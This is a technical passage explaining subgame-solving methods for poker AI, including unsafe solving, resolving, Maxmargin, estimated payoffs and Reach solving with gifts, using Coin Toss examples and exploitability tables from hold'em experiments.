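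Ganzfried and Sandholm brought the method to no-limit hold'em, where blueprints left even more room for improvement. They cite one program whose strategy had an exploitability of 800 mbb/h even within its own abstraction, which is more than a player would lose by folding every hand. CFR visits each situation in the last betting round only occasionally during training, so the blueprint is especially rough there. After some grouping of hands and bets, a subgame that covers just this round is small enough for a linear program to solve exactly. The poker program can also start the subgame from the actual pot size, which corrects errors from rounding the opponent's earlier bets.

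In the last round, each player could hold any of 1,081 hands. Finding the blueprint's probability for every pair of hands would have taken more than a million lookups, so earlier programs had treated the two players' hands as independent. Ganzfried and Sandholm calculated the probabilities for each player separately, multiplied them, and set the result to zero for any pair that shared a card. Their program averaged about eight seconds on each hand that reached that round.

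Two versions of the program, one with subgame solving and one without, played against the two strongest programs from the 2013 computer poker competition. Subgame solving added 87 ± 50 mbb/h against Hyperborean and 29 ± 25 against Slumbot. These figures cover only hands in which both versions reached the last round, so the gain over all hands was smaller. The versions also differed in another way: in the last round, the one without subgame solving always chose the blueprint's most probable action, while the one with it randomized. The method was still appealing because it won more money from strong opponents, though neither opponent was trying to find its weaknesses.

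One example hand shows how much the program relied on its assumption that the opponent had followed the blueprint. The program held a ten and an eight, and the public cards were king, queen, jack, six and two. About a quarter of the opponent's possible hands were weaker, but the program calculated that it had no chance of holding the better hand, because a player following the blueprint would not have bet and called as the opponent had with any weaker hand. An opponent who played differently could easily have held a weaker hand.

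The danger of this assumption depends on how much the opponent can do inside the subgame. In Coin Toss, player 1 makes no decisions after Play, so player 1 can punish a bad guess only by changing how often each coin reaches the subgame. In other games, the opponent might be able to punish any weak strategy through decisions inside the subgame, and the solver would then have to guard against them. Ganzfried and Sandholm prove that unsafe solving gives low exploitability when this condition holds, though they call the result "somewhat trivial". They suggest that some forms of poker might satisfy the condition but don't show that any does.

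### The cost in Leduc Hold'em

Burch and colleagues compared unsafe solving with the first method that guaranteed no increase in exploitability. They used a version of Leduc Hold'em with six cards and 936 information sets, which is small enough for a program to calculate exactly how much a worst-case opponent could win.

In one experiment, Burch and colleagues started with a blueprint from a crude abstraction. A player holding a jack could not tell whether the public card was a queen or a king, and a player holding a king could not tell a jack from a queen. This blueprint had an exploitability of 0.382 chips per hand. The researchers then solved the second betting round again with each method, this time letting the players see exactly which public card was dealt.

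| Method for the second round | Exploitability (chips per hand) |
|---|---|
| Original blueprint | 0.382 |
| Unsafe solving | 0.39 |
| Safe solving | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Both new strategies did better against the original blueprint than the blueprint had done against itself, and the unsafe one won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one. But a worst-case opponent could win 0.10 to 0.16 chips per hand more from the unsafe strategy than from the safe one, which is 25 to 40 times the unsafe strategy's advantage. The match against the blueprint also favored unsafe solving, because the opponent had followed the blueprint in the first round. Burch and colleagues caution that the unsafe strategy was about as exploitable as the blueprint only by coincidence. In other situations it can be less exploitable or much more exploitable, and Brown and Sandholm later found similar variation in larger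 poker games.

A second experiment ruled out the weak blueprint as the cause. Burch and colleagues started from an almost exact equilibrium, with an exploitability below 2.5 × 10^−11 chips per hand, discarded its second-round strategy and computed a replacement. With more iterations, exploitability kept falling towards zero under the safe method but levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand under the unsafe one. This version of unsafe solving was designed to approximate undominated strategies, so avoiding dominated play was not enough to fix the problem.

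The safe method was only about a tenth of a percent slower than the unsafe one. Burch and colleagues conclude that unsafe solving may be worth using when a player has reliable information about how the opponent played earlier in the hand. Otherwise, they recommend the safe method.

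## Safe subgame solving

In the safe method that Burch and colleagues recommend, the program adds a decision to the start of the subgame, where the opponent chooses, for each possible hand, whether to enter the subgame or take a fixed payoff. This choice replaces any assumption about how the opponent played earlier in the hand. The subgame with the added choice is called a gadget game. If the program solves the gadget game exactly and plays the solution, it is no more exploitable than if it had kept to the blueprint.

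### The resolving gadget game

The first gadget game, which researchers call resolving, works as follows:

1. For each hand the opponent might hold at the start of the subgame, the program calculates the counterfactual best-response value under the blueprint. This is the most the opponent can earn from there against the blueprint, supposing the opponent had tried to get there.
2. The gadget game begins with a deal. The probability of each pair of hands is proportional to the chance that the cards and the program's own earlier strategy would lead to it if the opponent always tried to reach the subgame.
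3. The opponent sees their own hand and makes a choice. Declining ends the game and pays the value calculated for that hand in step 1. Entering starts the subgame.
4. Inside the subgame, both players act under the normal rules, in as much detail as the program has time to handle.
5. The program computes an equilibrium of the whole gadget game. It plays its own side of the solution and discards the opponent's side.

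The gadget game's deal uses the program's own blueprint but not the opponent's. This is reasonable because the program has a record of its own strategy. In Coin Toss, unsafe solving assumed that 60% of the coins reaching the subgame were heads. The gadget game instead deals heads and tails equally often and lets player 1 decide which coins to bring into the subgame.

Against player 2's blueprint, player 1 earns an average of $0 by choosing Play with heads and $0.50 by choosing it with tails, so these are the fixed payoffs. If player 2 always guessed heads, as unsafe solving recommended, player 1 would decline with heads and enter with tails, earning $1 instead of $0.50. Always guessing heads therefore costs player 2 money in the gadget game, so it cannot be a solution.

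### Why the solution is no more exploitable than the blueprint

The opponent can decline with every hand, so the opponent's average result in the gadget game is at least the average of the fixed payoffs. The program can keep the opponent from averaging more by playing the blueprint inside the subgame. Entering then earns the opponent no more than declining, because the fixed payoff is the best possible result against the blueprint. The game is zero-sum, so in equilibrium the opponent earns exactly the average of the fixed payoffs.

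Suppose the opponent could still earn more than the fixed payoff by entering with one hand. The opponent could then enter with that hand, decline with all the others, and finish above the average, which is impossible in equilibrium. The new strategy therefore does not raise the opponent's expected payoff with any hand.

Exploitability concerns the whole game, so Burch and colleagues extend this statement about the subgame by working backwards. At the opponent's last decision before the subgame, the value of each action is an average over the cards and the program's choices outside the subgame, which have not changed. None of the values in that average has risen, so the opponent's best action is worth no more than before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier decision, back to the start of the hand. A best response to the new strategy therefore earns no more than a best response to the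 blueprint.

The backward argument also holds for a program that solves subgames throughout a match. It solves only the subgames it reaches, but it would have solved any other subgame the same way. The opponent therefore effectively faces a strategy in which every subgame has been solved again, and the opponent's values do not rise in any of them.

The guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game whose players remember what they have seen. It also assumes that the fixed payoffs and the solution are exact. Burch and colleagues give a bound for when both are approximate. If the fixed payoffs come from an approximate equilibrium in which the opponent could gain at most ε₁ at any entry point, and the program solves the gadget game to within ε₂, exploitability rises by at most (*N* − 1)ε₁ + ε₂. Here *N* is the number of information sets from which the opponent can enter the subgame. Small payoff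 errors can therefore add up across the opponent's possible hands.

### The blueprint is still a solution

The proof relies on the program being able to play the blueprint inside the gadget game. If it does, the opponent earns exactly the average of the fixed payoffs, as in any other equilibrium, so the blueprint is itself a solution. This is a weakness in the method, because nothing in the gadget game favors a better solution.

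In Coin Toss, the fixed payoffs impose two conditions on player 2. Holding player 1 to $0 with heads requires guessing heads at least half the time. Holding player 1 to $0.50 with tails requires guessing tails at least a quarter of the time. Player 2 can do anything with the remaining quarter, including forfeiting, which is never a good idea. Three of the solutions are:

| Guess heads | Guess tails | Forfeit | Player 1's average with a best response |
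|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% (the blueprint) | $0.50 |
| 75% | 25% | 0% | $0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | $0.25 |

In the second solution, player 2 never forfeits, but the strategy is just as exploitable as the blueprint. Player 1 always sells for $0.50 when the coin lands heads, so player 2 gains nothing by guessing heads correctly more often.

The optimal strategy, 25% heads and 75% tails, does not solve the gadget game because it lets player 1 earn $0.50 by playing heads, and the gadget game allows only $0. This concession would be harmless, since player 1 can already get $0.50 by selling, but the resolving gadget game does not include the payoff for selling. Reach solving, covered in the next section, adds that information.

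Resolving was originally meant to save memory, so it makes sense that it tolerates the blueprint. A program could store a strategy for the early part of the game, keep only the opponent's values at the start of each subgame, and reconstruct the rest when needed. Burch and colleagues calculated that solving limit hold'em this way would take less than 16 gigabytes instead of hundreds of terabytes. It would also take more computing time, because the program had to solve every subgame again on each pass through the early part of the game.

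Resolving often improves the blueprint in practice, as it did in the Leduc experiment. CFR does not start from the blueprint, so it may converge to a better solution, but resolving does not guarantee this.

### Margins and Maxmargin

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, proposed a way to choose among the solutions. They measured how much worse off the new strategy leaves the opponent. For an opponent's hand *h*, the margin is

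*M*(*h*) = CBV(*h*, blueprint) − CBV(*h*, new strategy),

where CBV is the counterfactual best-response value. Resolving only requires every margin to be at least zero. Maxmargin solving chooses the new strategy that makes the smallest margin as large as possible:

maximize, over new strategies, the minimum of *M*(*h*) over all hands *h*.

*Solving Endgames in Large Imperfect-Information Games such as Poker* (Ha, 2016), a thesis by one of maxmargin's inventors, presents both methods as linear programs. The linear program for resolving has constraints but nothing to maximize, so any strategy that satisfies the constraints is a solution. Maxmargin adds one variable, a lower limit on all the margins, and maximizes it.

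Large subgames are easier to solve with CFR than with a linear program, but CFR must be run on a game. Maxmargin therefore has its own gadget game, in which the opponent cannot decline to enter the subgame. The opponent instead chooses which hand to hold, and chance then deals the program a hand. Each of the opponent's payoffs is reduced by the chosen hand's value under the blueprint, so the opponent's best result with a hand is the negative of that hand's margin. The opponent therefore picks the hand with the smallest margin, and the program does best by maximizing the smallest margin.

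In Coin Toss, let *q* be the probability that player 2 guesses heads, with no forfeiting. Play earns player 1 an average of 1 − 2*q* with heads and 2*q* − 1 with tails, so the margins are

- heads: 0 − (1 − 2*q*) = 2*q* − 1
- tails: 0.5 − (2*q* − 1) = 1.5 − 2*q*

Raising *q* increases the first margin and reduces the second. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at *q* = 5/8, where both are $0.25. Maxmargin therefore guesses heads 5/8 of the time and tails 3/8. Player 1 then earns −$0.25 by playing heads and $0.25 by playing tails. Player 1's best response is to sell heads for $0.50 and play tails for $0.25, which averages $0.375. This is better for Player 2 than the blueprint's $0.50 but far from the optimal $0.

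Maxmargin also guarantees an improvement if the opponent's best response enters the subgame with some hand. Exploitability then falls by at least the smallest margin multiplied by the probability that the cards and the program's own play allow that hand to reach the subgame. In Coin Toss, player 1's best response enters with tails, which comes up half the time, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.5 × $0.25 = $0.125, equal to the actual drop from $0.50 to $0.375. If the best response avoids the subgame, the guarantee does not apply. Ha observes that an opponent who enters anyway has already made a mistake.

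The inventors tested the method on an improved version of Nyx, which had finished second in one of the no-limit events at the 2014 computer poker competition. They recomputed the last betting round in about 2,000 subgames, without grouping any hands. The average smallest margin was −518.5 mbb/h for unsafe solving, 8.8 for resolving and 101.5 for Maxmargin. The negative figure means that, in a typical subgame, unsafe solving left at least one of the opponent's hands much better off than it was against the original strategy. This figure describes only the worst hand in each subgame, and the opponent has to be dealt that hand and reach the subgame with it, so it does not mean that exploitability rose by 518.5 mbb/h.

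Every Maxmargin solution also solves the resolving game, but the resolving game has other solutions that Maxmargin excludes. Kubíček and colleagues showed in 2026 that some of these can be better. One example is the even split in Coin Toss, which costs player 2 only $0.25.

### Replacing upper bounds with estimates

Safe methods had been available for about three years before Libratus, but poker programs did not use them. Brown and Sandholm say this was because the methods did substantially worse than unsafe solving in head-to-head play, which they attribute to excessive caution. The fixed payoffs were upper bounds, equal to the most that a perfect opponent could win against the blueprint.

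These payoffs are a poor guide when the blueprint is flawed. If the blueprint plays badly against some hand, the fixed payoff for that hand is high, and the new strategy can meet the condition while still playing badly against it. If the blueprint holds another hand to a very low payoff, the new strategy must do the same, even if that weakens its defense against more dangerous hands. The Coin Toss blueprint has both faults. It gives player 1 $0.50 for playing tails, when optimal play would hold that to −$0.50, and $0 for playing heads, when optimal play would allow $0.50.

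Libratus instead used estimates of what the opponent would earn if Libratus played the subgames well. Let σ* be the least exploitable strategy that differs from the blueprint only inside the subgames. If the fixed payoffs equal the opponent's values against σ*, resolving produces a strategy no more exploitable than σ*. In Coin Toss, those payoffs are $0.50 for heads and −$0.50 for tails. Player 2 must then guess heads at least 25% of the time and tails at least 75%, and only the optimal strategy does both.

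Finding σ* would mean solving all the subgames together, since the best strategy in one depends on the others. The gadget game requires only one number for each hand the opponent might hold, not σ* itself. Brown and Sandholm found that an abstraction can estimate a game's value well even when the strategy it produces is poor. They solved a shortened form of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round, and found that player 2 wins about 37 mbb/h when both sides play perfectly. They then solved an abstraction only 0.02% as large. A perfect opponent could beat the resulting player 1 strategy by 112 mbb/h and the player 2 strategy by 21 mbb/h, but the abstraction gave an estimate of 35 mbb/h for the game's value to player 2, only 2 below the true figure.

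A likely reason is that the abstraction handicaps both players in similar ways, so their errors partly cancel when they play each other. This example is only suggestive, because 35 and 37 are averages over the entire game, while the gadget game requires accurate values for individual hands in individual subgames. Errors in those values could cancel in the average.

In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm took the estimates from the opponent's final strategy in the CFR run that produced the blueprint. This strategy approaches a best response within the abstraction, so the estimates required almost no extra computation.

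### What an error in the estimates can cost

Using estimates gives up strict safety. If the estimates are wrong, the new strategy can be more exploitable than the blueprint. In its place, Brown and Sandholm prove a bound that depends on the size of the errors. Let Δ be the largest difference between an estimate and the opponent's true value against σ*, over every hand in every subgame. If the program applies Maxmargin with these estimates, then

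exploitability of the new strategy ≤ exploitability of σ* + 2Δ.

Each Δ comes from a separate step of the proof:

- The opponent's true values against σ* exceed the estimates by at most Δ. Measured against the estimates, σ* therefore has no margin below −Δ. Maxmargin finds the largest possible minimum margin, so its solution has no margin below −Δ either, and no hand earns the opponent more than its estimate plus Δ.
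- The estimate itself may be up to Δ above the true value. No hand therefore earns the opponent more than its true value against σ* plus 2Δ.

The backward argument used for resolving extends this limit to the start of the game, because averaging over cards and choosing the best action cannot make the gap larger than 2Δ.

Suppose the estimates in Coin Toss are $0.40 for heads and −$0.40 for tails, each wrong by $0.10. Making the margins equal gives *q* = 0.30 instead of the optimal 0.25. Player 1 can then average $0.05, well within the theorem's limit of $0.20. If both estimates are $0.10 too high, the errors do no harm, because Maxmargin depends only on the difference between the estimates. But the theorem's limit is not useful when the estimates are very poor. The blueprint's own values of $0 and $0.50 are wrong by as much as $1, which gives a limit of $2, more than the $1 a game that Player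 2 would lose by forfeiting every time.

The 2017 version of the theorem covers games with no private actions, and poker qualifies because every bet is public. The blueprint can come from an abstraction in which players forget earlier cards, as Libratus's did, but the solver must maximize the smallest margin. Brown and Sandholm note that the solver will do this if the subgame contains no abstraction. Libratus's subgames distinguished every hand but limited the bet sizes, so they were not free of abstraction.

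The theorem is proved for Maxmargin, but Brown and Sandholm report that resolving does far better when the payoffs are estimates. Maxmargin is more sensitive to errors in the estimates because it is designed to beat every one by as much as possible. A program could keep the original guarantee by adding the old resolving conditions as constraints, but Brown and Sandholm's main results do not include this combination.

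### Allowing for uncertainty in the estimates

Treating an estimate as exact can lead a solver to make bad trades. Brown and Sandholm give an example with two opponent's hands, whose estimated values are 1 and 10. The program can choose between two strategies:

| | Opponent's value with the first hand | Opponent's value with the second hand |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 1 | 10 |
| Strategy A | 0.99 | 9.99 |
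| Strategy B | 1.01 | 0 |

The methods described so far choose strategy A because strategy B leaves the first hand with a margin of −0.01. But strategy B gains almost 10 on the second. If the estimates could easily be wrong by 1, a shortfall of 0.01 is negligible, and strategy B is clearly better.

Distributional alternative payoffs add this uncertainty to the gadget game by replacing each fixed payoff with a random number from a distribution centered on the estimate. Only the opponent sees this number before choosing whether to enter the subgame, so the opponent enters whenever the number is lower than the value of entering.

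Suppose the two hands are equally likely and the payoff for declining with each hand follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Against strategy A, entering with either hand is worth almost the same as the average payoff for declining with that hand. The opponent gains about 0.39 with each hand by entering after low draws and declining after high ones, for an overall average of 5.89. Against strategy B, the opponent makes a similar gain with the first hand but almost never has reason to enter with the second. The opponent's overall average is then 5.70, so the program now prefers strategy B.

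The width of the distribution determines how heavily the solver relies on the estimates. A very narrow distribution gives almost the same result as ordinary resolving. With a very wide one, the solver maximizes the sum of all the margins, even if some are negative. The opponent then enters the subgame about equally often with every hand, so the method becomes a form of unsafe solving with a different assumption about the opponent's hands.

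A random payoff with infinitely many possible values makes the gadget game infinitely large, so Brown and Sandholm solve a finite game in its place. In the finite game, the opponent enters with a probability equal to the chance that the random payoff is below the current value of entering. They prove that solving this game gives the program an equilibrium strategy for the infinite one. Their experiments used a smoother version of the entry rule. They set the standard deviation for each hand to the difference between the hand's value in the blueprint and its true best-response value against the blueprint, and describe this choice as a heuristic that works well.

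### Exploitability in flop and turn hold'em

Brown and Sandholm compared the methods on three shortened forms of no-limit hold'em, small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round, which follows the first three public cards (the flop). The full strategies for its small and large versions took up 1.1 and 4 gigabytes. Turn hold'em adds a fourth public card (the turn) and a third betting round, and its strategy took up 35 gigabytes. Both players had the same few bet sizes, so the experiment did not test responses to unexpected bets.

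Each blueprint distinguished every hand until the last betting round, where it grouped similar hands. For each betting sequence, the abstractions sorted the flop's 1,286,792 information sets into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, and the turn's 55,190,538 into 200, 2,000 or 20,000. The program then solved the last round again with each method. The results below are in mbb/h, and the two columns with estimated payoffs use resolving rather than Maxmargin.

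| Game and number of groups | Blueprint | Unsafe | Resolving | Maxmargin | Estimated payoffs | Estimated and distributional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop, 200 | 88.7 | 14.7 | 60.2 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| Small flop, 2,000 | 37.4 | 3.96 | 17.8 | 14.0 | 6.26 | 6.25 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 9.13 | 0.55 | 5.41 | 4.34 | 2.42 | 3.43 |
| Large flop, 200 | 283.7 | 65.6 | 179.6 | 134.7 | 52.6 | 49.6 |
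| Large flop, 2,000 | 165.2 | 38.2 | 101.7 | 77.9 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 41.4 | 396.8 | 23.1 | 19.5 | 30.1 | 10.5 |
| Turn, 200 | 684.6 | 130.4 | 454.9 | 427.6 | 120.6 | 119.4 |
| Turn, 2,000 | 465.1 | 86.0 | 321.5 | 299.6 | 89.4 | 87.8 |
| Turn, 20,000 | 345.5 | 79.3 | 251.8 | 234.4 | 76.4 | 74.4 |

Unsafe solving was less exploitable than both strictly safe methods in eight of the nine cases, often by a wide margin. In the ninth, large flop hold'em with 30,000 groups, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397 mbb/h. This blueprint was the best of the three for that game, so starting from a good blueprint does not prevent the failure. It does not reliably cause the failure either, since unsafe solving had its best result in the small game with the same number of groups. Brown and Sandholm treat the case as an example of the method's variability and do not identify a cause.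 A program playing full no-limit hold'em could not detect such a failure by calculating its own exploitability, because the game is too large.

Maxmargin beat resolving in every case, but both left much room for improvement. In turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, Maxmargin cut exploitability by about a third, while estimated payoffs cut it by more than three quarters. This is the main evidence that giving up strict safety was worthwhile. Estimated payoffs did worse than the strictly safe methods only in the case where unsafe solving failed, and they still improved on the blueprint there. Adding distributional payoffs reduced exploitability in that case from 30.1 to 10.5 mbb/h, and it helped in every other case except small flop hold'em with 30,000 groups.

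The combination of estimated and distributional payoffs did better than unsafe solving in five cases and worse in four, so its main advantage is that it avoided unsafe solving's disastrous result. It also left substantial weaknesses. Even the best figure in the table for turn hold'em, 74.4 mbb/h, is more than the 50 mbb/h that a professional aims to win, though only a perfect opponent could win that much.

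The Libratus paper reprints some of these results with a row labeled "safe subgame solving". The figures in that row match the version with estimated and distributional payoffs plus an adjustment for the opponent's earlier mistakes, so "safe" there does not guarantee that the strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. The Libratus paper's figures for the small flop game are also ten times those in the 2017 paper, although the ratios between methods are the same.

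Libratus used both unsafe and safe solving. When a hand first reached the third betting round, it solved the subgame once with the unsafe method, which often performs well and needs less information computed in advance. It used safe solving for every later subgame in the hand. The quality of a safe solution depends on the strategy it replaces, so any weakness introduced by the first, unsafe solution could carry over into the later ones.

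## Using the cost of an opponent's earlier mistakes

The safe methods described so far guard against every hand the opponent might hold, including hands that a competent opponent would have folded much earlier. Brown and Sandholm give the example of the two of spades with the seven of hearts, which players consider the worst starting hand in heads-up no-limit hold'em. The opponent should fold it immediately, because every other action loses more on average. Yet in every later subgame, resolving and Maxmargin both prevent the opponent from earning more than a fixed payoff with this hand, even if that weakens the program's defense against hands the opponent is much more likely to have.

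Libratus relaxed this requirement with Reach subgame solving. An opponent who still holds the two and the seven in the third betting round has already made a mistake by not folding at the start. Libratus can therefore let the hand earn somewhat more from there than it would against the blueprint, as long as folding at the start would have been at least as good. DeepStack used otherwise similar methods but did not make this adjustment.

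### Gifts

The gift at each of the opponent's decisions on the way to the subgame is the cost of any mistake made there:

gift = CBV(best action) − CBV(action taken),

where CBV is the counterfactual best-response value under the blueprint.

Suppose an opponent holding a two and a seven would lose the small blind of 50 chips by folding, but 80 chips on average by calling against the blueprint. Calling is then a gift of 30 chips. Reach solving adds these 30 chips to the hand's fixed payoff in the gadget game. This makes declining to enter the subgame more attractive with that hand, so the solver can concentrate on other hands. Even if the hand earned 30 chips more in every later subgame, calling would only be as good as folding.

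If the opponent made several mistakes, the gifts add up. Suppose the opponent reached the subgame with a particular hand after a first mistake that cost $0.20 and a second that cost $0.30, and the new strategy lets that hand earn $0.50 more. At the second decision, the action taken is now $0.20 better than the best alternative, so the opponent's value there rises by $0.20. At the first decision, that increase only cancels the cost of the first mistake, so the opponent's value at the start of the hand is unchanged and the backward argument for resolving still holds.

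The program does not need to know that the opponent has made a mistake, because each hand the opponent might hold has its own gift. Calling may be a 30-chip mistake with a two and a seven but no mistake with two aces. Unsafe solving gives no weight to a hand that the blueprint would always have folded and places no limit on what that hand can win, whereas reach solving only raises the limit.

### Coin Toss with gifts

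In a version of Coin Toss where Sell ends the game immediately, Sell pays player 1 $0.50 with heads, while Play is worth $0 against the blueprint. The gift is the $0.50 that player 1 gives up by choosing Play with heads. With tails, Play is the better action, so the gift is zero. The fixed payoff rises from $0 to $0.50 for heads and stays at $0.50 for tails.

Reach solving can use either of the earlier gadget games. With resolving, player 2 must now guess heads and tails at least 25% of the time each. The optimal strategy, 25% heads and 75% tails, meets this condition, but ordinary resolving ruled it out. The blueprint also meets it, so the solver may return a strategy no better than the blueprint.

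Reach-Maxmargin maximizes the smallest reach margin, which is the ordinary margin plus the gifts. If player 2 guesses heads with probability *q* and never forfeits, the reach margins are

- heads: 0.5 − (1 − 2*q*) = 2*q* − 0.5
- tails: 0.5 − (2*q* − 1) = 1.5 − 2*q*

They are equal at *q* = 1/2, where both are $0.50. Player 2 therefore guesses heads and tails equally often, and Play is worth $0 to player 1 whichever way the coin lands. Player 1's best response is to sell heads for $0.50 and play tails for $0, which averages $0.25, compared with $0.375 under ordinary Maxmargin. Reach-Maxmargin still misses the optimum because it is designed to beat the fixed payoff for heads by as much as possible, even though player 1 can always sell heads and avoid the subgame.

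The first theorem in Brown and Sandholm's 2017 paper guarantees this improvement, in the same way as Maxmargin's guarantee but with the reach margin instead of the ordinary margin. Player 1's best response enters with tails, which comes up half the time and has a reach margin of $0.50. The guaranteed reduction is therefore 0.5 × $0.50 = $0.25, which is exactly the drop from the blueprint's $0.50. The last line of the published proof has an extra factor of one half, which would guarantee a reduction of only $0.125, and the actual drop satisfies that bound too.

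### Sharing a gift among subgames

A single mistake can lead to many different subgames, depending on the public cards that follow. The opponent effectively faces the new strategies in all of them at once, so if each subgame used the whole gift, the program could give back more than the mistake had cost the opponent.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which a public chance event after Play leads to one of two identical subgames with equal probability. The blueprint strategy is to guess heads and tails equally often in both. With heads, Play is therefore worth $0 and Sell is worth $0.50.

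If player 2 changes only the first subgame, always guessing tails there is safe. With heads, player 1 then earns $1 in the first subgame and $0 in the second, so Play averages $0.50, the same as Sell. With tails, Play averages −$0.50, also the same as Sell. This strategy is optimal for player 2 and holds player 1 to an average of zero. But if player 2 reasons the same way in the second subgame and always guesses tails there too, Play with heads is worth $1. Player 1 can then play heads and sell tails for −$0.50, averaging $0.25, as much as the blueprint allowed.

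To prevent this, the increases in all the subgames, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that subgame, must not add up to more than the gift. In the example, the fixed payoff for heads can rise to $1 in one subgame or to $0.50 in both. Brown and Sandholm's standard method raises it by the same amount in every subgame.

The alternative action may also be worth less than its value in the blueprint. Suppose Sell leads to its own subgame, and solving that subgame cuts the value of selling heads from $0.50 to $0.25. A program that still assumes a gift of $0.50 might let player 1 earn $0.50 by playing heads. The strategy is still safe, because player 1 does no better than against the blueprint, but the improvement after Sell is wasted.

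Brown and Sandholm therefore use a lower bound on the gift. It compares the action taken only with alternatives that end the game immediately, because subgame solving cannot change the value of those alternatives. Before the last betting round, folding is generally the only such action in poker, so the bound mainly measures what the opponent lost by playing hands it should have folded. It ignores losses from other mistakes, such as calling when raising would have been better. In Coin Toss, if Sell led to another subgame, the bound would be zero and Reach-Maxmargin would give the same result as Maxmargin.

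The theorem's guaranteed reduction requires the lower bound, but safety does not. Brown and Sandholm suggest that an accurate estimate of the gift may work better in practice. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) uses estimates in Obscuro, a program for a form of chess in which players cannot see the whole board. Obscuro calculates gifts from both players' current strategies rather than from a best response, because its strategy deep in the game tree may be too inaccurate for best-response values to be meaningful.

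### The effect on exploitability

Brown and Sandholm tested gifts in the same shortened forms of hold'em as the other methods. In the table below, "split" means they shared each gift among subgames, as the theory requires. "Unsplit" means they multiplied each gift by the number of possible deals of the public cards, which is 1,755 for the flop. The unsplit method treats each subgame as if it were the only one the program would change. All figures are exploitability in mbb/h.

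| Game and number of groups | Maxmargin | With split gifts | With unsplit gifts | Estimated and distributional payoffs | With split gifts | With unsplit gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop, 200 | 30.05 | 29.88 | 24.87 | 10.44 | 10.21 | 9.56 |
| Small flop, 2,000 | 13.99 | 13.90 | 9.81 | 6.25 | 5.80 | 4.92 |
| Small flop, 30,000 | 4.34 | 4.15 | 2.59 | 3.43 | 2.26 | 1.73 |
| Large flop, 200 | 134.7 | 134.0 | 130.3 | 49.56 | 49.33 | 49.13 |
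| Large flop, 2,000 | 77.89 | 72.22 | 66.79 | 38.98 | 38.52 | 37.22 |
| Large flop, 30,000 | 19.50 | 18.80 | 16.41 | 10.54 | 9.84 | 8.78 |
| Turn, 200 | 427.6 | 424.4 | 333.4 | 119.4 | 116.8 | 113.3 |
| Turn, 2,000 | 299.6 | 298.3 | 229.4 | 87.83 | 85.80 | 83.24 |
| Turn, 20,000 | 234.4 | 233.5 | 175.5 | 74.35 | 72.59 | 70.68 |

Gifts reduced exploitability in every case. Split gifts improved on Maxmargin by less than 1% in six of the nine cases, and by at most 7%. The gains were small because many subgames gain nothing from their share, while others would benefit from a much larger one. Unsplit gifts always did better, improving on Maxmargin by 3% to 40%.

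Estimated payoffs reduced exploitability more than gifts did. In turn hold'em with 20,000 groups, unsplit gifts cut Maxmargin's exploitability from 234 to 176 mbb/h, whereas switching to estimated and distributional payoffs cut it to 74. Adding gifts to those payoffs brought a small further gain. With those payoffs, Maxmargin beat unsafe solving in five cases without gifts, six with split gifts and seven with unsplit gifts.

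Unsplit gifts weaken the theoretical guarantee, and scaling gifts up too far can increase exploitability. In one form of flop hold'em, Brown and Sandholm multiplied the gifts in Reach-Maxmargin by a range of factors, where zero gives ordinary Maxmargin and one gives the theoretically correct method. Exploitability was lowest at a factor of about 1,000, but at 100,000 it was higher than with no gifts. With payoffs inflated this much, the program hardly defends against some hands, and a worst-case opponent can profit by playing them instead of folding. In most of the other games they tried, exploitability kept falling as the factor rose. The best factor depends on the game, and researchers cannot measure it for full no-limit hold'em.

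The published tests of the complete Libratus program against another poker program do not isolate the effect of gifts.

### Limiting losses or profiting from mistakes

Miltersen and Sørensen regarded giving back an opponent's gift as a defect, which equilibrium refinements are meant to prevent. Zhang and Sandholm, who had a different aim, describe it as an advantage of Reach solving, because a program that can give gifts back can choose from more strategies without losing safety.

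The conflict is clear in Guess-the-Ace, where player 1 should never offer the $1,000. Suppose player 2's blueprint is the sensible answer, "not the ace". An offer then costs player 1 $980.77 on average and stopping costs nothing, so the gift is $980.77. Ordinary resolving requires player 2 to keep the cost of an offer at $980.77 or more, which only the sensible answer does. Adding the gift raises player 1's fixed payoff from −$980.77 to zero. Every answer then meets the condition, even always guessing the ace, which still costs player 1 $19.23 on average. Reach-Maxmargin would keep the sensible answer, since player 1 has only one information set and player 2 gains nothing elsewhere by letting player 1 lose less there.

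When the opponent has more than one possible hand, there may be a trade-off. The table below shows how three strategies for Coin Toss perform against a best response and against a player 1 who plays heads and sells tails, the reverse of the best response to Maxmargin.

| Player 2's strategy | Guess heads | Player 1's average with a best response | Player 1's average when playing heads and selling tails |
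|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmargin | 62.5% | +$0.375 | −$0.375 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 50% | +$0.25 | −$0.25 |
| Optimal | 25% | $0 | $0 |

Reach-Maxmargin loses less than Maxmargin to the best opponent and wins less from this weak one. The optimal strategy breaks even against both. An equilibrium refinement could not recover the lost profit, because refinements only choose among equilibria and player 2 has only one equilibrium strategy in Coin Toss.

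Reach solving aims to limit worst-case loss. It lets an opponent recover part of what it lost through a mistake if this helps the program defend against hands that a strong opponent would actually hold. Refinements aim to profit from fallible opponents without raising the worst-case loss. Many amateurs play weak hands they should fold, and a program using gifts may win less against them than it could. The size of this shortfall is unknown because Brown and Sandholm's experiments with gifts measured only exploitability.

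The aims are compatible when several strategies have the same worst case. A program could use gifts to widen its choice of safe strategies, then apply a refinement to choose among the solutions. Kubíček and colleagues developed a refinement for gadget games but leave testing it with Reach-Maxmargin to future work. They also note that giving gifts back typically requires information from outside the subgame, which their refinement does not need.

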